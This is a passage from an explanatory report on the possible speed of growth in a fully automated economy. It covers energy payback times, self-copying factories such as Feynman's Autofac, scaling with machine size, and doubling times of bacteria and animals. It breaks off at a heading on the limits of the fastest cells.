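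Taking apart houses, shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most, even if the planner recovered an unrealistically large share of their value. People still use most of these buildings, and the parts of a house are of little use in a factory.

The model starts with a mature automated economy, which overstates early growth because investors would need time to redirect their money and the first robot crews would still be learning. It also starts from the present mix of industries. Companies would probably have begun building more automated plants and machinery before automation was complete, so this second simplification understates early growth.

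### Objections to the changeover estimate

Prices would have to coordinate a real changeover, since no planner would direct it. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use and might draw more people into factory jobs. The planner's path is still close to a best case, since it includes no failed projects and no factories delayed by missing parts.

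AI may also spread slowly. Binder replies that this would delay the growth but not prevent it, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether the technology will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This argument is weaker for the first doubling than for the distant future. If companies took four years to adopt the machines, the time from the technology's arrival to the first doubling would be about twice as long.

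A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. The author, replying as djbinder, saw little risk of this during steady growth but was less sure about the changeover. He doubted that chips would slow the changeover, but he had not looked into it in detail and admitted that his model could miss a shortage within a broader industry.

In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. If one eight-chip server can direct 30 robots, as Binder's estimate of the human brain's computing power implies, the robots would need about 670,000 servers with more than 5 million AI chips. At $425,000 each, the servers would cost about $280 billion, or 1% of a year's US output. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, the cost would be about $28 trillion, nearly a full year's output. Binder accepts that computing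 costs a thousand times higher could strongly slow growth, but expects them to fall quickly. His estimates also assume that the research needed to create capable AI and robots is already complete.

The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a different difficulty, which they call weak links: when production needs many tasks, the ones that improve slowly hold back total output. Better machines raised productivity in American businesses mainly by taking over more tasks. They calculate that if these businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023, even if machines had improved just as much.

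This is compatible with Binder's model, which assumes that machines have taken over every task in production. But it is a reason to doubt that growth will be rapid before then. While people still do some essential tasks, making the other tasks cheaper adds less and less to output. The four-to-five-year changeover can't properly begin until machines can do nearly all the work in mines, factories, power plants and construction.

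## Energy payback time as a limit

The growth rates so far come from prices and company accounts. Energy allows a separate estimate from physical quantities, because every mine, mill and factory uses power, and the equipment that supplies it takes energy to build. A solar panel's embodied energy is all the energy used to make it, from raw materials to finished product. Its energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver that much energy.

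Suppose a panel costs 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day. It pays back its energy in ten days. A thousand of these panels deliver 10,000 MJ a day, which is enough to make another hundred, so their number can grow by at most 10% a day. In general,

g ≤ 1 / energy payback time.

At 0.1 per day, the panels double in 0.693/0.1 = 6.9 days if each one starts generating power as soon as it is finished. An economy that runs entirely on these panels can't keep growing faster than this unless it becomes more energy-efficient. Using energy for anything other than making panels slows growth. If half the energy goes to other uses, the doubling time rises to 13.9 days.

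A power source can grow faster than its own payback time allows as long as it also draws energy from other sources. World solar capacity rose from 1,555 gigawatts to about 2,157 in 2024, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. With a payback time of about a year, making the new panels took roughly a third as much energy as all the world's panels delivered that year. Panel makers could have used more energy than solar power supplied because they also run on coal and hydroelectricity, but an economy powered only by the sun would not have that option.

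### Energy return on investment

Energy researchers often compare power sources by their energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a system delivers over its life divided by the energy spent to build and run it. Solar panels use almost no energy once installed, so their EROI is roughly their working life divided by their payback time. Fraunhofer ISE gives the example of a system in Sicily with a payback time of about one year and a working life of 20 years, for an EROI of 20.

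EROI says little about speed, because it counts energy delivered in the twentieth year as much as energy delivered in the first. If panels last T years and have a payback time of P years, their fastest growth rate is

g = (1 − exp(−gT)) / P.

The term in brackets is the share of all panels ever made that still work. In a fast-growing stock, most panels are young, so this share is close to one.

| Working life | Payback time | EROI | Fastest doubling time |
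|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 1 year | 60 | 8.3 months |
| 20 years | 1 year | 20 | 8.3 months |
| 2 years | 1 year | 2 | 10.4 months |
| 1 year | 0.1 years | 10 | 25 days |

Tripling the life of a 20-year panel triples its EROI but does not increase the growth rate. The system in the last row has half the EROI of an ordinary panel but grows ten times as fast.

A low enough EROI stops growth. At an EROI of 1, panels deliver only enough energy to replace themselves. Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, uses an economic model to show that long-run growth requires an EROI above some threshold, and that only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can sustain that growth. For this to happen, either the panels' energy inputs must be substitutable and the EROI high enough, or robots must make the panels and be made from robots and energy. A fully automated economy would meet the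 second condition.

Rankings by EROI can therefore mislead anyone interested in growth. *Energy intensities, EROIs (energy returned on invested), and energy payback times* finds EROIs about ten times higher for nuclear, hydroelectric, coal and gas plants than for solar and wind, when the storage that solar and wind need is included. Other researchers dispute its methods. Even if the figures are right, part of the advantage of dams and nuclear plants comes from their long lives, which would hardly matter to an economy that doubled every year.

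### Payback times today

Solar panels now have an energy payback time of about one year, depending on location, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), the newest edition of the Fraunhofer survey. The 2025 edition gives separate figures for northern and southern Europe. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) compares types of panel on a European roof for the International Energy Agency's solar programme. *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (pv magazine, 2021) shows the effect of location most clearly, with Fraunhofer's results for one Chinese-made panel in different countries.

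| System | Payback time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon panels, European roof | 1.2 years | Frischknecht |
| Cadmium telluride panels, European roof | 0.9 years | Frischknecht |
| European-made system, northern Europe | 1.1 years | Fraunhofer ISE |
| European-made system, southern Europe | 0.9 years | Fraunhofer ISE |
| Chinese-made silicon panel, roof in Canada | 1.42 years | pv magazine |
| The same panel, roof in India | 0.44 years | pv magazine |

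Manufacturers have shortened the energy payback time mainly by using less material. Cells used about 16 grams of silicon per watt in 2004 and 2 grams in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE. pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026) reports that thinner wafers and finer cutting wires have reduced silicon use further. Panels made now probably have a somewhat shorter payback time than those in Frischknecht's 2021 data.

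Other energy sources have similar payback times. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (2026), Binder concludes from published studies that the energy payback time is around a year across current methods of producing energy.

These figures depend on how researchers count energy. Primary energy is energy in its original form, such as the coal a power station burns, while delivered energy is what reaches the user. A typical coal station burns about 3 MJ of fuel for each MJ of electricity. Most studies of solar panels therefore credit a panel with the fuel it saves rather than the electricity it produces.

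Suppose the 100 MJ used to make the earlier panel was 60 MJ of electricity and 40 MJ of fuel burned for heat. Measured as primary energy, making the panel took 3 × 60 + 40 = 220 MJ and its output is equivalent to 30 MJ a day, so payback takes 7.3 days. Measured as delivered energy, payback still takes ten days. The two methods agree only if the factory uses only electricity.

Delivered energy is the better measure for a machine economy that runs on solar power, because its panels would not save any power-station fuel. Frischknecht's figure of 1.2 years for silicon panels counts primary energy. The delivered-energy figure is also 1.2 years if all the energy used to make the panels was electricity. It would be 3.6 years if all of that energy was fuel and a solar-powered factory replaced each MJ of fuel with a MJ of electricity. The true figure lies between the two, and electric furnaces often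 need less energy than the fuel-burning ones they replace.

Primary accounting may also explain much of the gap between India and Canada. India is sunnier, but not three times as sunny. Its coal stations burn a lot of fuel for each unit of electricity, so a panel there is credited with saving more primary energy. Canada gets most of its electricity from dams, so a panel there saves less.

### The solar breeder

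An older proposal, the solar breeder, applies the same arithmetic to a single factory that makes solar panels and runs on power from panels it has made.

If a factory makes 100 megawatts of solar panels a year and the panels have an energy payback time of one year, making them takes as much energy as 100 megawatts of panels deliver in a year. The factory therefore has to use its first year's output to power itself. It can then sell everything it makes for the next 19 years, until its own panels wear out. If its owner instead used every panel to power new panel factories, the number of panels could double in about eight months.

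This works only if the array powers the whole supply chain. Much of the energy in a panel goes into purifying silicon and making glass and aluminium, often at other sites. A factory that only assembles panels could run on a much smaller array, but it would still depend on outside power for most of the energy in its product. The factory would also need energy to build a second one, and a panel's payback time usually leaves out that energy or spreads it over decades.

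### Payback times by industry

Binder calculates a similar payback time for each industry from his input-output tables. For steel, it is how long the industry would take to make the steel needed to build and maintain its own equipment, including the steel its suppliers use in the process. The whole economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time of any industry it depends on.

He assumes day-and-night operation, robots instead of workers, and no offices or other capital that only people need. He then compares the present energy supply with one in which electricity from large solar farms replaces fossil fuels.

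| Industry | Payback with present energy sources | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 per year | 0.48 per year |

Energy has the longest payback time in both cases, but with present sources electric power takes only about as long as machine tools. The whole economy doubles in seven months (a growth rate of 1.15 per year), far more slowly than any single industry's limit. These rates include no construction delays, which is why 1.15 is higher than the 0.88 per year that Binder found earlier for similar methods. The 30-day payback time for electric power counts only electricity, so it leaves out much of the energy in a power station's steel and concrete,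 which comes from coal and gas that the tables assign to other industries.

In the solar economy, nearly all energy is electricity, and the payback time of 572 days (1.6 years) covers almost all of it. This payback time alone limits growth to 0.64 per year. The economy grows at 0.48 per year, doubling in 17 months instead of seven. About three-quarters of its electricity is used to build and maintain the power supply.

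### A solar system that lasts one year

Solar panels take so long to return the energy used to make them partly because manufacturers build them to survive decades of weather. Binder asks how quickly a system could return that energy if each part only had to work for a year. He chose solar power because fossil fuels are finite and warm the climate, while large nuclear plants take too long to build. He allows for decades of engineering progress but excludes molecular manufacturing.

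His panel is a plastic film that machines roll out and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs infrared. At a sunny site, the panel averages 40 watts per square metre over day and night. Making a square metre takes 4.1 MJ of energy, which it generates in 1.2 days.

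The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the film. Converters raise the voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power to users. Iron-air batteries store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron, and release it by letting the iron rust. Only about 55% of the stored energy is recovered, but the ore is almost free and the batteries need about a tenth as much material as lithium-ion ones. The table shows how many days each part adds to the payback time of a system with batteries.

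| Transmission distance | Panels | Cables and converters | Batteries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 days | 0.8 days | 1.9 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km | 1.8 days | 6.6 days | 2.0 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 2.3 days | 23.8 days | 2.2 days | 28.4 days |

Cables and converters account for almost two-thirds of the payback time when power is transmitted 1,000 km. Moving factories closer to the panels would shorten that time much more than improving the panels would.

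Factories could also use less energy to make each kilogram of material, but chemistry sets a minimum, such as the energy needed to extract a metal from its ore. If every material in the 1,000 km system took only its minimum, payback would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum. Most of the improvement over today's solar farms therefore comes from using less material, which is also how manufacturers shortened payback in the past.

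Some of the parts have never worked at scale. Binder assumes that the panels turn 25% of sunlight into electricity, as the best commercial silicon panels do. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28%, but nobody has deployed such panels widely. If the film were only 15% efficient, the system would need two-thirds more film, and the energy payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 12.

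The batteries' durability is less certain, because they depend on an iron-based catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, while the design requires a year. Simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%. An economy could also do without batteries and run only in daylight. The 1,000 km system would then have an energy payback time of 12.3 days, because its lines would have to carry the midday peak and would need about 2.5 times as much conductor. The main effect would be that factories stand idle at night.

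### The energy in the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the power supply to double every 7.2 days if the factories that build it took no energy to construct. But, as with robots, when growth is faster, a larger share of the energy used to construct the factory must be counted toward each product.

Aluminium for the power lines shows the size of the effect. Binder describes a smelting cell that takes 2.6 million MJ to build. The aluminium it makes in a year has an embodied energy of 62 million MJ. The cell's break-even time, after which as much energy has gone into its aluminium as went into building the cell, is therefore about 16 days.

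If the economy grows at a rate of λ per day, the number of cells has to grow at the same rate. For every MJ that goes into aluminium, another 16λ MJ has to go into new cells. At 5% growth a day, λ is 0.05, so the new cells add 80% to the energy needed for the aluminium.

Making aluminium accounts for 2.97 of the 10.4 days. Multiplying this by the break-even time, before rounding, gives 46. Adding up the same product for all 36 processes that Binder considers gives 154, so the payback time including factories is

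10.4 + 154λ days.

The growth rate multiplied by this payback time can't exceed 1, and at the fastest possible rate it equals 1:

10.4λ + 154λ² = 1.

The positive solution is

λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) = 0.0536 per day.

The energy payback time, including factories, is 18.7 days, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.0536, or about 13 days. Nearly half of the energy goes into factories and their equipment.

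Delays add a few days to the doubling time. The parts of the power system tie up energy for an average of only 2.4 days before they start to deliver power, which includes the wait until morning for a solar field finished at sunset. Most factories take two to three weeks to build, but aluminium cells and porcelain kilns take up to five because their linings have to heat up slowly. Applying the earlier lag equation to both the power system and its factories gives a doubling time of 16 days.

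| Design | Payback without factories | Doubling time with free factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transmission or batteries | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Batteries only | 4.3 days | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no batteries | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km with batteries | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

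The simplest design has an energy payback time one-sixth as long as the last design's, but it doubles less than twice as fast because more than four-fifths of its energy goes into factories. For the same reason, lighter panels would barely shorten its doubling time.

The last column assumes that all the factories stand side by side. Materials usually travel between sites and wait to be loaded and unloaded. If each step in the supply chain adds up to 12 days of such waiting, the doubling times for the four designs range from about ten days to a month.

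Claude, an AI model, supplied many of the numbers behind these results. It helped develop the solar design and estimated the lightest factory that could carry out each process and how long each factory would take to build. No company has built a factory to these specifications. Binder compared the break-even times of the ten most important processes with those of similar industries today. Seven are up to six times shorter, two are longer, and the one for trucks is 19 times shorter because his trucks would run around the clock.

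A stronger check is to use the capital that American industry has now. With the same solar design but today's factories and supply chains, the system doubles in 32 days, before counting delays. This result doesn't depend on the factory estimates, but it does depend on the design of the panels, lines and batteries. If those parts needed three times as much energy as Binder estimates, and the factories three times as much for the same output, the power supply would double in about 29 days instead of 13, still far faster than today's economy could.

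Fast growth also makes the one-year lifetime less important. If the power supply doubles every 16 days, only about 7% of all the panels ever made are more than 60 days old, so perovskite panels and battery catalysts that failed after two months would slow growth only a little. Once growth stopped, however, the economy would have to replace the whole system six times a year.

### Materials and the rest of the economy

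A power supply that doubled every 16 days would soon run short of some elements. Binder calculates that demand for iodine and caesium, both ingredients of his perovskite, would exceed known reserves at about 100 terawatts. The smallest system he considers, 18 terawatts, would reach that size in about six weeks. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and he expects that designs without caesium are possible. Tin would run short at about 1,000 terawatts. Covering all of the world's land with solar cells would provide about 6,000 terawatts, only a little more than eight doublings from 18.

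These doubling times apply to energy alone, and the rest of the economy may grow more slowly. In the input-output model, making energy free raises growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. Even with unlimited power, an economy that used today's methods to make machinery, steel and everything else would still take five and a half months to double.

The economy could double in weeks only if engineers redesigned its other industries as thoroughly as Binder redesigned solar power. He thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and need more precise manufacturing. Their production speed is harder to calculate from physical limits, because the energy needed to make a robot doesn't show how many machines have to work on it or for how long.

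## Factories that produce their own mass, and the effect of size

Energy figures can't show how long machines have to work on a robot, but weight gives a rough idea. If a workshop weighs ten tons and turns out 200 kg of machine parts a week, it produces its own weight in 50 weeks. That is a first guess at how long it would take to copy itself:

own-mass time = weight of the workshop / weight of what it makes in a year.

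The doubling time follows from this figure in the same way as from the payback time. The method doesn't use prices, so wages and depreciated values can't distort it. But it works only if a kilogram of what the workshop makes is about as hard to produce as a kilogram of the workshop itself.

### Printers, machine shops and car plants

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle give an effective copying time of one to three months for solid printers (now called 3D printers), which typically weigh 200–500 kg. A printer can't make its own motors or electronics, so this is best understood as the time it takes to print its own weight. Freitas and Merkle estimate months to a year for a modern machine shop or industrial park.

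The engineer Carl Feynman (2024) estimates in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* that one machinist in a 6,250 kg machine shop would take about a year to build another. The last column of the table gives the output that these times require.

| Workshop | Weight | Own-mass time | Output per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, slow printer | 200 kg | 3 months | 2 kg |
| Large, fast printer | 500 kg | 1 month | 16 kg |
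| Machine shop with one machinist | 6,250 kg | 1 year | 17 kg |

If the machinist works 2,000 hours a year, the shop makes about 3 kg of finished machinery per working hour. A single machine tool can seem much faster. A three-ton milling machine running nonstop and finishing 10 kg of parts an hour would make its own weight in parts in under two weeks, but other machines still have to grind, harden and assemble those parts.

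How long a car plant takes to produce its own mass depends mainly on what one counts. Suppose a plant makes 250,000 cars a year at 1.6 tons each, or 400,000 tons in all. If its presses, robots and conveyors weigh 100,000 tons, it produces their weight in three months. If including the buildings brings the total to 400,000 tons, it takes a year. If suppliers make three-quarters of each car by weight, the plant itself contributes only 100,000 tons a year and takes four years to match that total. These weights are illustrative, but the same choices arise for any real plant.

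### Hanson's one-month doubling

Hanson used factory figures to argue for much faster growth than the 18-month doubling in his formal model. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, while the number of workers grows far more slowly. If machines replaced almost all factory workers, the economy could double every month or so. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy in which computer emulations of human brains do most of the work, suggests that world output may double every few weeks. He gives no calculation for the factory range, but it overlaps with Freitas and Merkle's figures for printers.

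Hanson also uses history to estimate a doubling time of about a month. By his estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The doubling time fell 250-fold and then 67-fold. Another fall of 67-fold to 250-fold would shorten it from 15 years to between three weeks and just under three months. These two falls are too few to establish a pattern, even when combined with the earlier, less certain ones he adds from the evolution of brains and genomes.

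For a whole economy to double in a month, A in the one-sector equation has to be at least 8.3 per year, about 17 times the 0.48 of US manufacturing. Much of this gap probably arises because the one-month figure leaves out the industries that supply the factory with steel, motors, chips and electricity. The input-output tables include those industries and give a doubling time of about a year. Hanson's range may describe how fast one factory could grow inside a much larger economy, but it doesn't show that the whole economy could grow that fast.

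### What weight leaves out

A ton of ball bearings takes far more work to make than a ton of rough castings, because every ball needs hardening and precise grinding. Chips are an extreme case, since they weigh almost nothing but spend about three months in production. The number of parts also matters. Freitas and Merkle mention a simple LEGO robot that copied itself much faster than its weight would suggest. They list other influences on copying time, including how much processing the raw material needs and how much of the control work happens outside the machine.

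Buildings cause the opposite problem because they can outweigh the machines inside them, yet a ton of concrete wall is much easier to make than a ton of machine tools. Counting buildings at their full weight makes copying look too slow, but it looks too fast if they are left out. The workshop's weight also excludes the power plants that run it.

Freitas and Merkle doubted that large self-copying factories would ever be profitable. Expanding one a millionfold takes about 20 doublings, or 2 to 20 years at the copying times they used. They assumed that the owner would have to pay skilled operators throughout and would end up with a nearly obsolete factory. Full automation removes the operators' wages, and obsolescence matters less if each new generation of machines can follow an improved design.

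### Why smaller machines copy faster

Suppose a lathe shrinks to a fifth of its size in every dimension, while its cutter still moves at the same speed in metres per second. The cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so the lathe removes 1/25 as much metal per hour. But it weighs only 1/125 as much, so it cuts its own weight in metal in a fifth of the time the full-size lathe takes.

| Quantity | Machine N times smaller | N = 5 |
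|---|---|---|
| Weight of the machine | 1/N³ | 1/125 |
| Metal it cuts per hour | 1/N² | 1/25 |
| Time to cut its own weight | 1/N | 1/5 |
| Power it needs per kilogram of machine | N | 5 |

Together, 125 small lathes therefore weigh as much as the original and cut five times as much metal. The last row assumes that cutting a kilogram of metal takes the same energy at any size.

Freitas and Merkle expect the copying time of a given machine design to be proportional to the machine's length, and therefore to the cube root of its weight. A machine a thousand times lighter would copy itself ten times as fast. In living things, copying time grows roughly with the fourth root of weight.

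### The Autofac

Feynman applies this scaling to a miniature machine shop he calls the Autofac. It is a metal shed about a metre on each side and weighs 50 kg. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 cm tall works with a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a tool grinder and a heat-treating oven. Other equipment makes ball bearings, winds motors, rolls threads and sheet metal, and draws wire. The software that controls the shop runs mostly in a distant data centre.

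To copy itself, the Autofac takes in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It builds a second shed against its own wall and fills it with tools. The remaining 10 kg comes out as scrap metal and used lubricant.

The calculation starts with the human-staffed shop. Feynman took the price of its machines, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated everything left as the cost of a machinist's labour. That came to about a year of work. A professional machinist agreed with the figure, which Feynman considers weak evidence. He then made three adjustments:

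| Step | Effect on copying time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-staffed shop | – | 1 year |
| Work around the clock | Divide by 4 | 13 weeks |
| Allow for a robot clumsier than a person | Multiply by 2 | 26 weeks |
| Shrink every dimension to a fifth | Divide by 5 | 5 weeks |

In a 2026 comment on Binder's work, Feynman also credited part of the gain to shorter-lived equipment, but the 2024 calculation does not include this factor. In both accounts, the reduction in size contributes most.

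One reader thought the Autofac should be much larger, because a bigger system could include more specialised and efficient tools. Feynman replied that speed would soon outweigh efficiency. He compared one Autofac with one full-size robotic shop that copies itself every 25 weeks:

| Time | Total weight of Autofacs | Total weight of full-size shops |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 tons | 6.25 tons |
| 1 year | 50 tons | 25 tons |
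| 2 years | 50,000 tons | 100 tons |

At these rates, the Autofacs overtake the full-size shops after about ten months, even though they start with less than a hundredth of the weight. Wear hardly slows their growth, because Feynman expects each Autofac to make at least seven copies, and even if each broke down right after its seventh, their number would still multiply by 1.99 every five weeks.

Small machines can make only small parts, so the Autofacs would eventually have to build larger versions of themselves, which could then build even larger ones. Since copying takes longer at each larger size, Feynman would do nearly all of it at the smallest scale and enlarge the machines only at the end.

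### What does not shrink well

Feynman lists electric motors, ovens and the flow of heat as exceptions to the scaling rule. Smaller machines need motors that are larger relative to their other parts. A small oven loses heat faster per kilogram of contents than a large one, because its surface shrinks less than its contents. If a tenth of the full-size shop's copying time didn't shrink at all, the Autofac would take about seven weeks to copy itself instead of five, and if three-tenths didn't shrink, it would take about eleven.

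Steelmaking can't be scaled down to fit in the shed, because a small mass of molten steel cools too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic metre, enough for about 100 Autofacs. A mill that made five batches a day could supply 15,000 Autofacs with a new load of steel every month. This could work at scale, but the mill and its mines would also have to double every five weeks, and Feynman excludes them from his estimate.

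Power is a tighter limit. An Autofac draws 3 kilowatts continuously and uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours to make one copy of itself. With an energy payback time of one year, roughly today's figure, building a 3-kilowatt power supply takes more than ten times that much energy. Autofacs that had to build their own power supply would therefore need at least eight months to double, however fast they worked. Binder's redesigned solar system would remove this limit if it worked.

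Feynman proposes wind power, but his case for having a group of Autofacs build one giant windmill is too optimistic. He assumes that a windmill's output rises with the fifth power of its height, when it rises with about the 2.4th power. Output is proportional to the area the blades sweep times the cube of the wind speed. The area grows with the square of the height, and wind speed grows with only about the seventh root. If the windmill's weight grows with the cube of its height, doubling the height gives a third less output per kilogram.

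In the 2026 discussion, Feynman urged Binder to consider a miniature economy as well. A further comment there pointed out that different parts of construction scale with different powers of N, from N⁰ to N³, so no single factor describes the whole economy. The spread is easy to see by comparing a ton of fifth-size machines with a ton of full-size ones:

| Requirement per ton of machines | Power of N | Multiple at N = 5 |
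|---|---|---|
| Steel | N⁰ | 1 |
| Surface to finish and paint | N¹ | 5 |
| Length of edges and welds | N² | 25 |
| Parts to handle and fit | N³ | 125 |

The last row matters most for control. A small lathe has as many parts as a large one, so people or computers must decide how to clamp, cut and fit 125 times as many parts per ton. In Binder's model, a $425,000 server can direct about 30 robots, or $14,000 of computing per robot. That is about $2 per kilogram of equipment in a full-size shop and about $280 in an Autofac. Feynman expects Autofacs to share computing, because much of machining is waiting for a tool to finish its cut, but the data centres would still have to grow along with the Autofacs.

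### Objections from people who know machining

One reader had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining, and described what still required people. The machines could often run unattended for six hours or more. But operators had to replace worn cutting edges once or twice a shift, then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting parts back to the right size. Metal shavings sometimes tangled so badly that somebody had to clear them every 15 minutes. The automated machines were still more productive than manual ones.

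Feynman thought a pair of robot arms could do all of these jobs, and that engineers could fix each software fault once and apply the fix to every Autofac. He was less sure about problems that need human help. If the number of Autofacs grew a thousandfold in a year, the problems per machine would have to fall just as fast, which he called "a hope and only a hope". He expected AI below human level to be enough, while another commenter thought the plan would need AI near or above human level. Full automation requires AI that can do every task, so this disagreement affects when Autofacs could work more than how fast they could multiply.

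Another reader asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit as precise as its own, since small errors might otherwise build up from copy to copy. Feynman replied that toolmakers had solved this problem between 1750 and 1840, with methods such as lapping, which grinds surfaces flat with abrasive powder. The robot could do this by hand.

The choice of simpler tools is harder to defend. Modern shops cut steel with carbide, a much harder material, while an Autofac would use hardened steel that it can soften, reshape and harden again. Critics replied that steel tools wear out faster and that industry had good reasons to replace them. One pointed out that motor cores consist of many thin steel plates, which factories stamp out in bulk. Milling each plate separately would take an enormous amount of time. Feynman agreed and pointed to the Autofac's sheet-rolling machine, but rolling doesn't cut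 the plates to shape.

He accepts some inefficiency as long as the products are worth more than the materials. But inefficient methods also take longer, and his starting estimate of one year may not include all of that extra time. He derived it from the prices of commercial machine tools, whose makers use specialised equipment that an Autofac would lack. He acknowledges he may have overlooked some highly productive machines. If general-purpose tools needed three times as many hours for the same work, an Autofac would take about 15 weeks to copy itself, even with its steel, electronics and power supplied from outside.

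## Growth rates of living things as a comparison

Living things need much less outside help than an Autofac. Pond plants and algae grow from air, water, minerals and sunlight, and some bacteria need little more than sugar and salts. These organisms show that physical systems can copy themselves from simple inputs in minutes to months.

### Doubling times in good conditions

*Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium first found in salt-marsh mud, is among the fastest-growing organisms known. *Draft Genome Sequence of the Fast-Growing Marine Bacterium Vibrio natriegens* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2013) gives its doubling time as 9.8 minutes. *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) cites a growth rate of up to 4.43 per hour, or a doubling time as short as 9.4 minutes.

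| Organism | What it grows on | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | Rich broth | 9.4 minutes |
| *Vibrio natriegens* | Sugar and salts | 21 minutes |
| *E. coli* | Rich broth | 20 minutes |
| *E. coli* | Sugar and salts | 55 minutes |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | Light, carbon dioxide, water, minerals | A couple of hours |
| Duckweed, a floating pond plant | Light, carbon dioxide, water, minerals | 1.3–4.5 days |
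| Fruit flies | Other organisms | 1–3 days |
| Rats | Other organisms | About 6 weeks |

The algae figure comes from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, and the rat figure comes from Forethought. The fruit-fly figure is the least certain because it comes from a reader's comment on Forethought's note.

These are the best results under good conditions. According to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*, a study of *Vibrio natriegens*, researchers have seen doubling times below ten minutes mainly in rich broth and only for short periods. The broth contains ready-made amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. When the bacteria have to make these themselves from sugar and salts, they take more than twice as long to double. A workshop that buys its motors and chips has the same kind of advantage over one that has to make them.

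### Generation time and doubling time

A population can double much faster than its members reach breeding age. If each female leaves R daughters after a generation of length T, then

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R.

A bacterium splits into two, so R is 2 and the doubling time equals the generation time. Suppose each female rat has four daughters at 12 weeks old and no more after that. The number of rats then quadruples every 12 weeks and doubles every six, which matches Forethought's figure. Later litters would shorten the doubling time, and early deaths would lengthen it. If each female fruit fly leaves 100 surviving daughters after two weeks, the population doubles every 2.1 days.

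Most members of a fast-growing population are young. A fruit fly takes about ten days to develop from egg to adult, so in a population that doubles every two days, only about one fly in 32 is an adult, and the rest are eggs, larvae and pupae. An economy of robots with the same proportions would have 31 robots under construction for every one at work. Unlike larvae, which feed and build themselves, half-built robots need other machines to work on them.

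### How copying time rises with size

Freitas and Merkle collected copying times for 126 species, from microbes to trees, and fitted this trend:

time in seconds = 1.78 × 10⁷ × (mass in kilograms)^(1/4).

The same chart also includes nine real or proposed artificial replicators. The formula gives doubling times of a reasonable order of magnitude for three familiar organisms, but all three can double faster than that.

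| Organism | Mass | Time from the formula | Fastest doubling time above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 53 minutes | 9.4 minutes |
| Fruit fly | 1 milligram | 6.5 days | 1–3 days |
| Rat | 300 grams | 5 months | 6 weeks |

One reason for the mismatch is that the data mix several kinds of time. In their appendix, Freitas and Merkle use the time between cell divisions for bacteria, gestation for mammals and birds, and the time to first flowering for trees. Only the first is a population doubling time. The formula also fits even these data loosely. It overstates a rat's gestation, which lasts about three weeks, by a factor of seven, and for a 70 kg person it gives 20 months instead of nine.

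Copying time rises with mass because a larger body takes in less energy for each kilogram it has to build. In animals, energy intake grows with roughly the 3/4 power of mass. One explanation is that food and oxygen reach the cells through branching networks, such as blood vessels, which serve large bodies less quickly. The time needed to build a body is then proportional to

mass / energy intake = M / M^(3/4) = M^(1/4).

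An animal 10,000 times heavier than another takes in only 1,000 times as much energy, so it needs ten times as long to take in the same energy per kilogram of body mass. Larger animals also produce a smaller mass of young relative to their own mass. Freitas and Merkle calculate that this ratio is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the parent's mass.

Machines of a single design should instead follow a cube root, as the miniature lathe showed. The difference is large across the full size range of living things. If we start from the formula's 53 minutes for a bacterium, a cube-root rule would give almost seven years for a rat.

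The formula uses the mass of the smallest unit that can copy itself, so a ton of well-fed bacteria doubles as quickly as a gram. This makes the trend a poor guide to industry, where the smallest self-copying unit is a whole network of mines, mills and factories. If that network weighed a million tons, the formula would give a copying time of 100 years, compared with about one year from the input-output tables.

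### What limits the fastest cells

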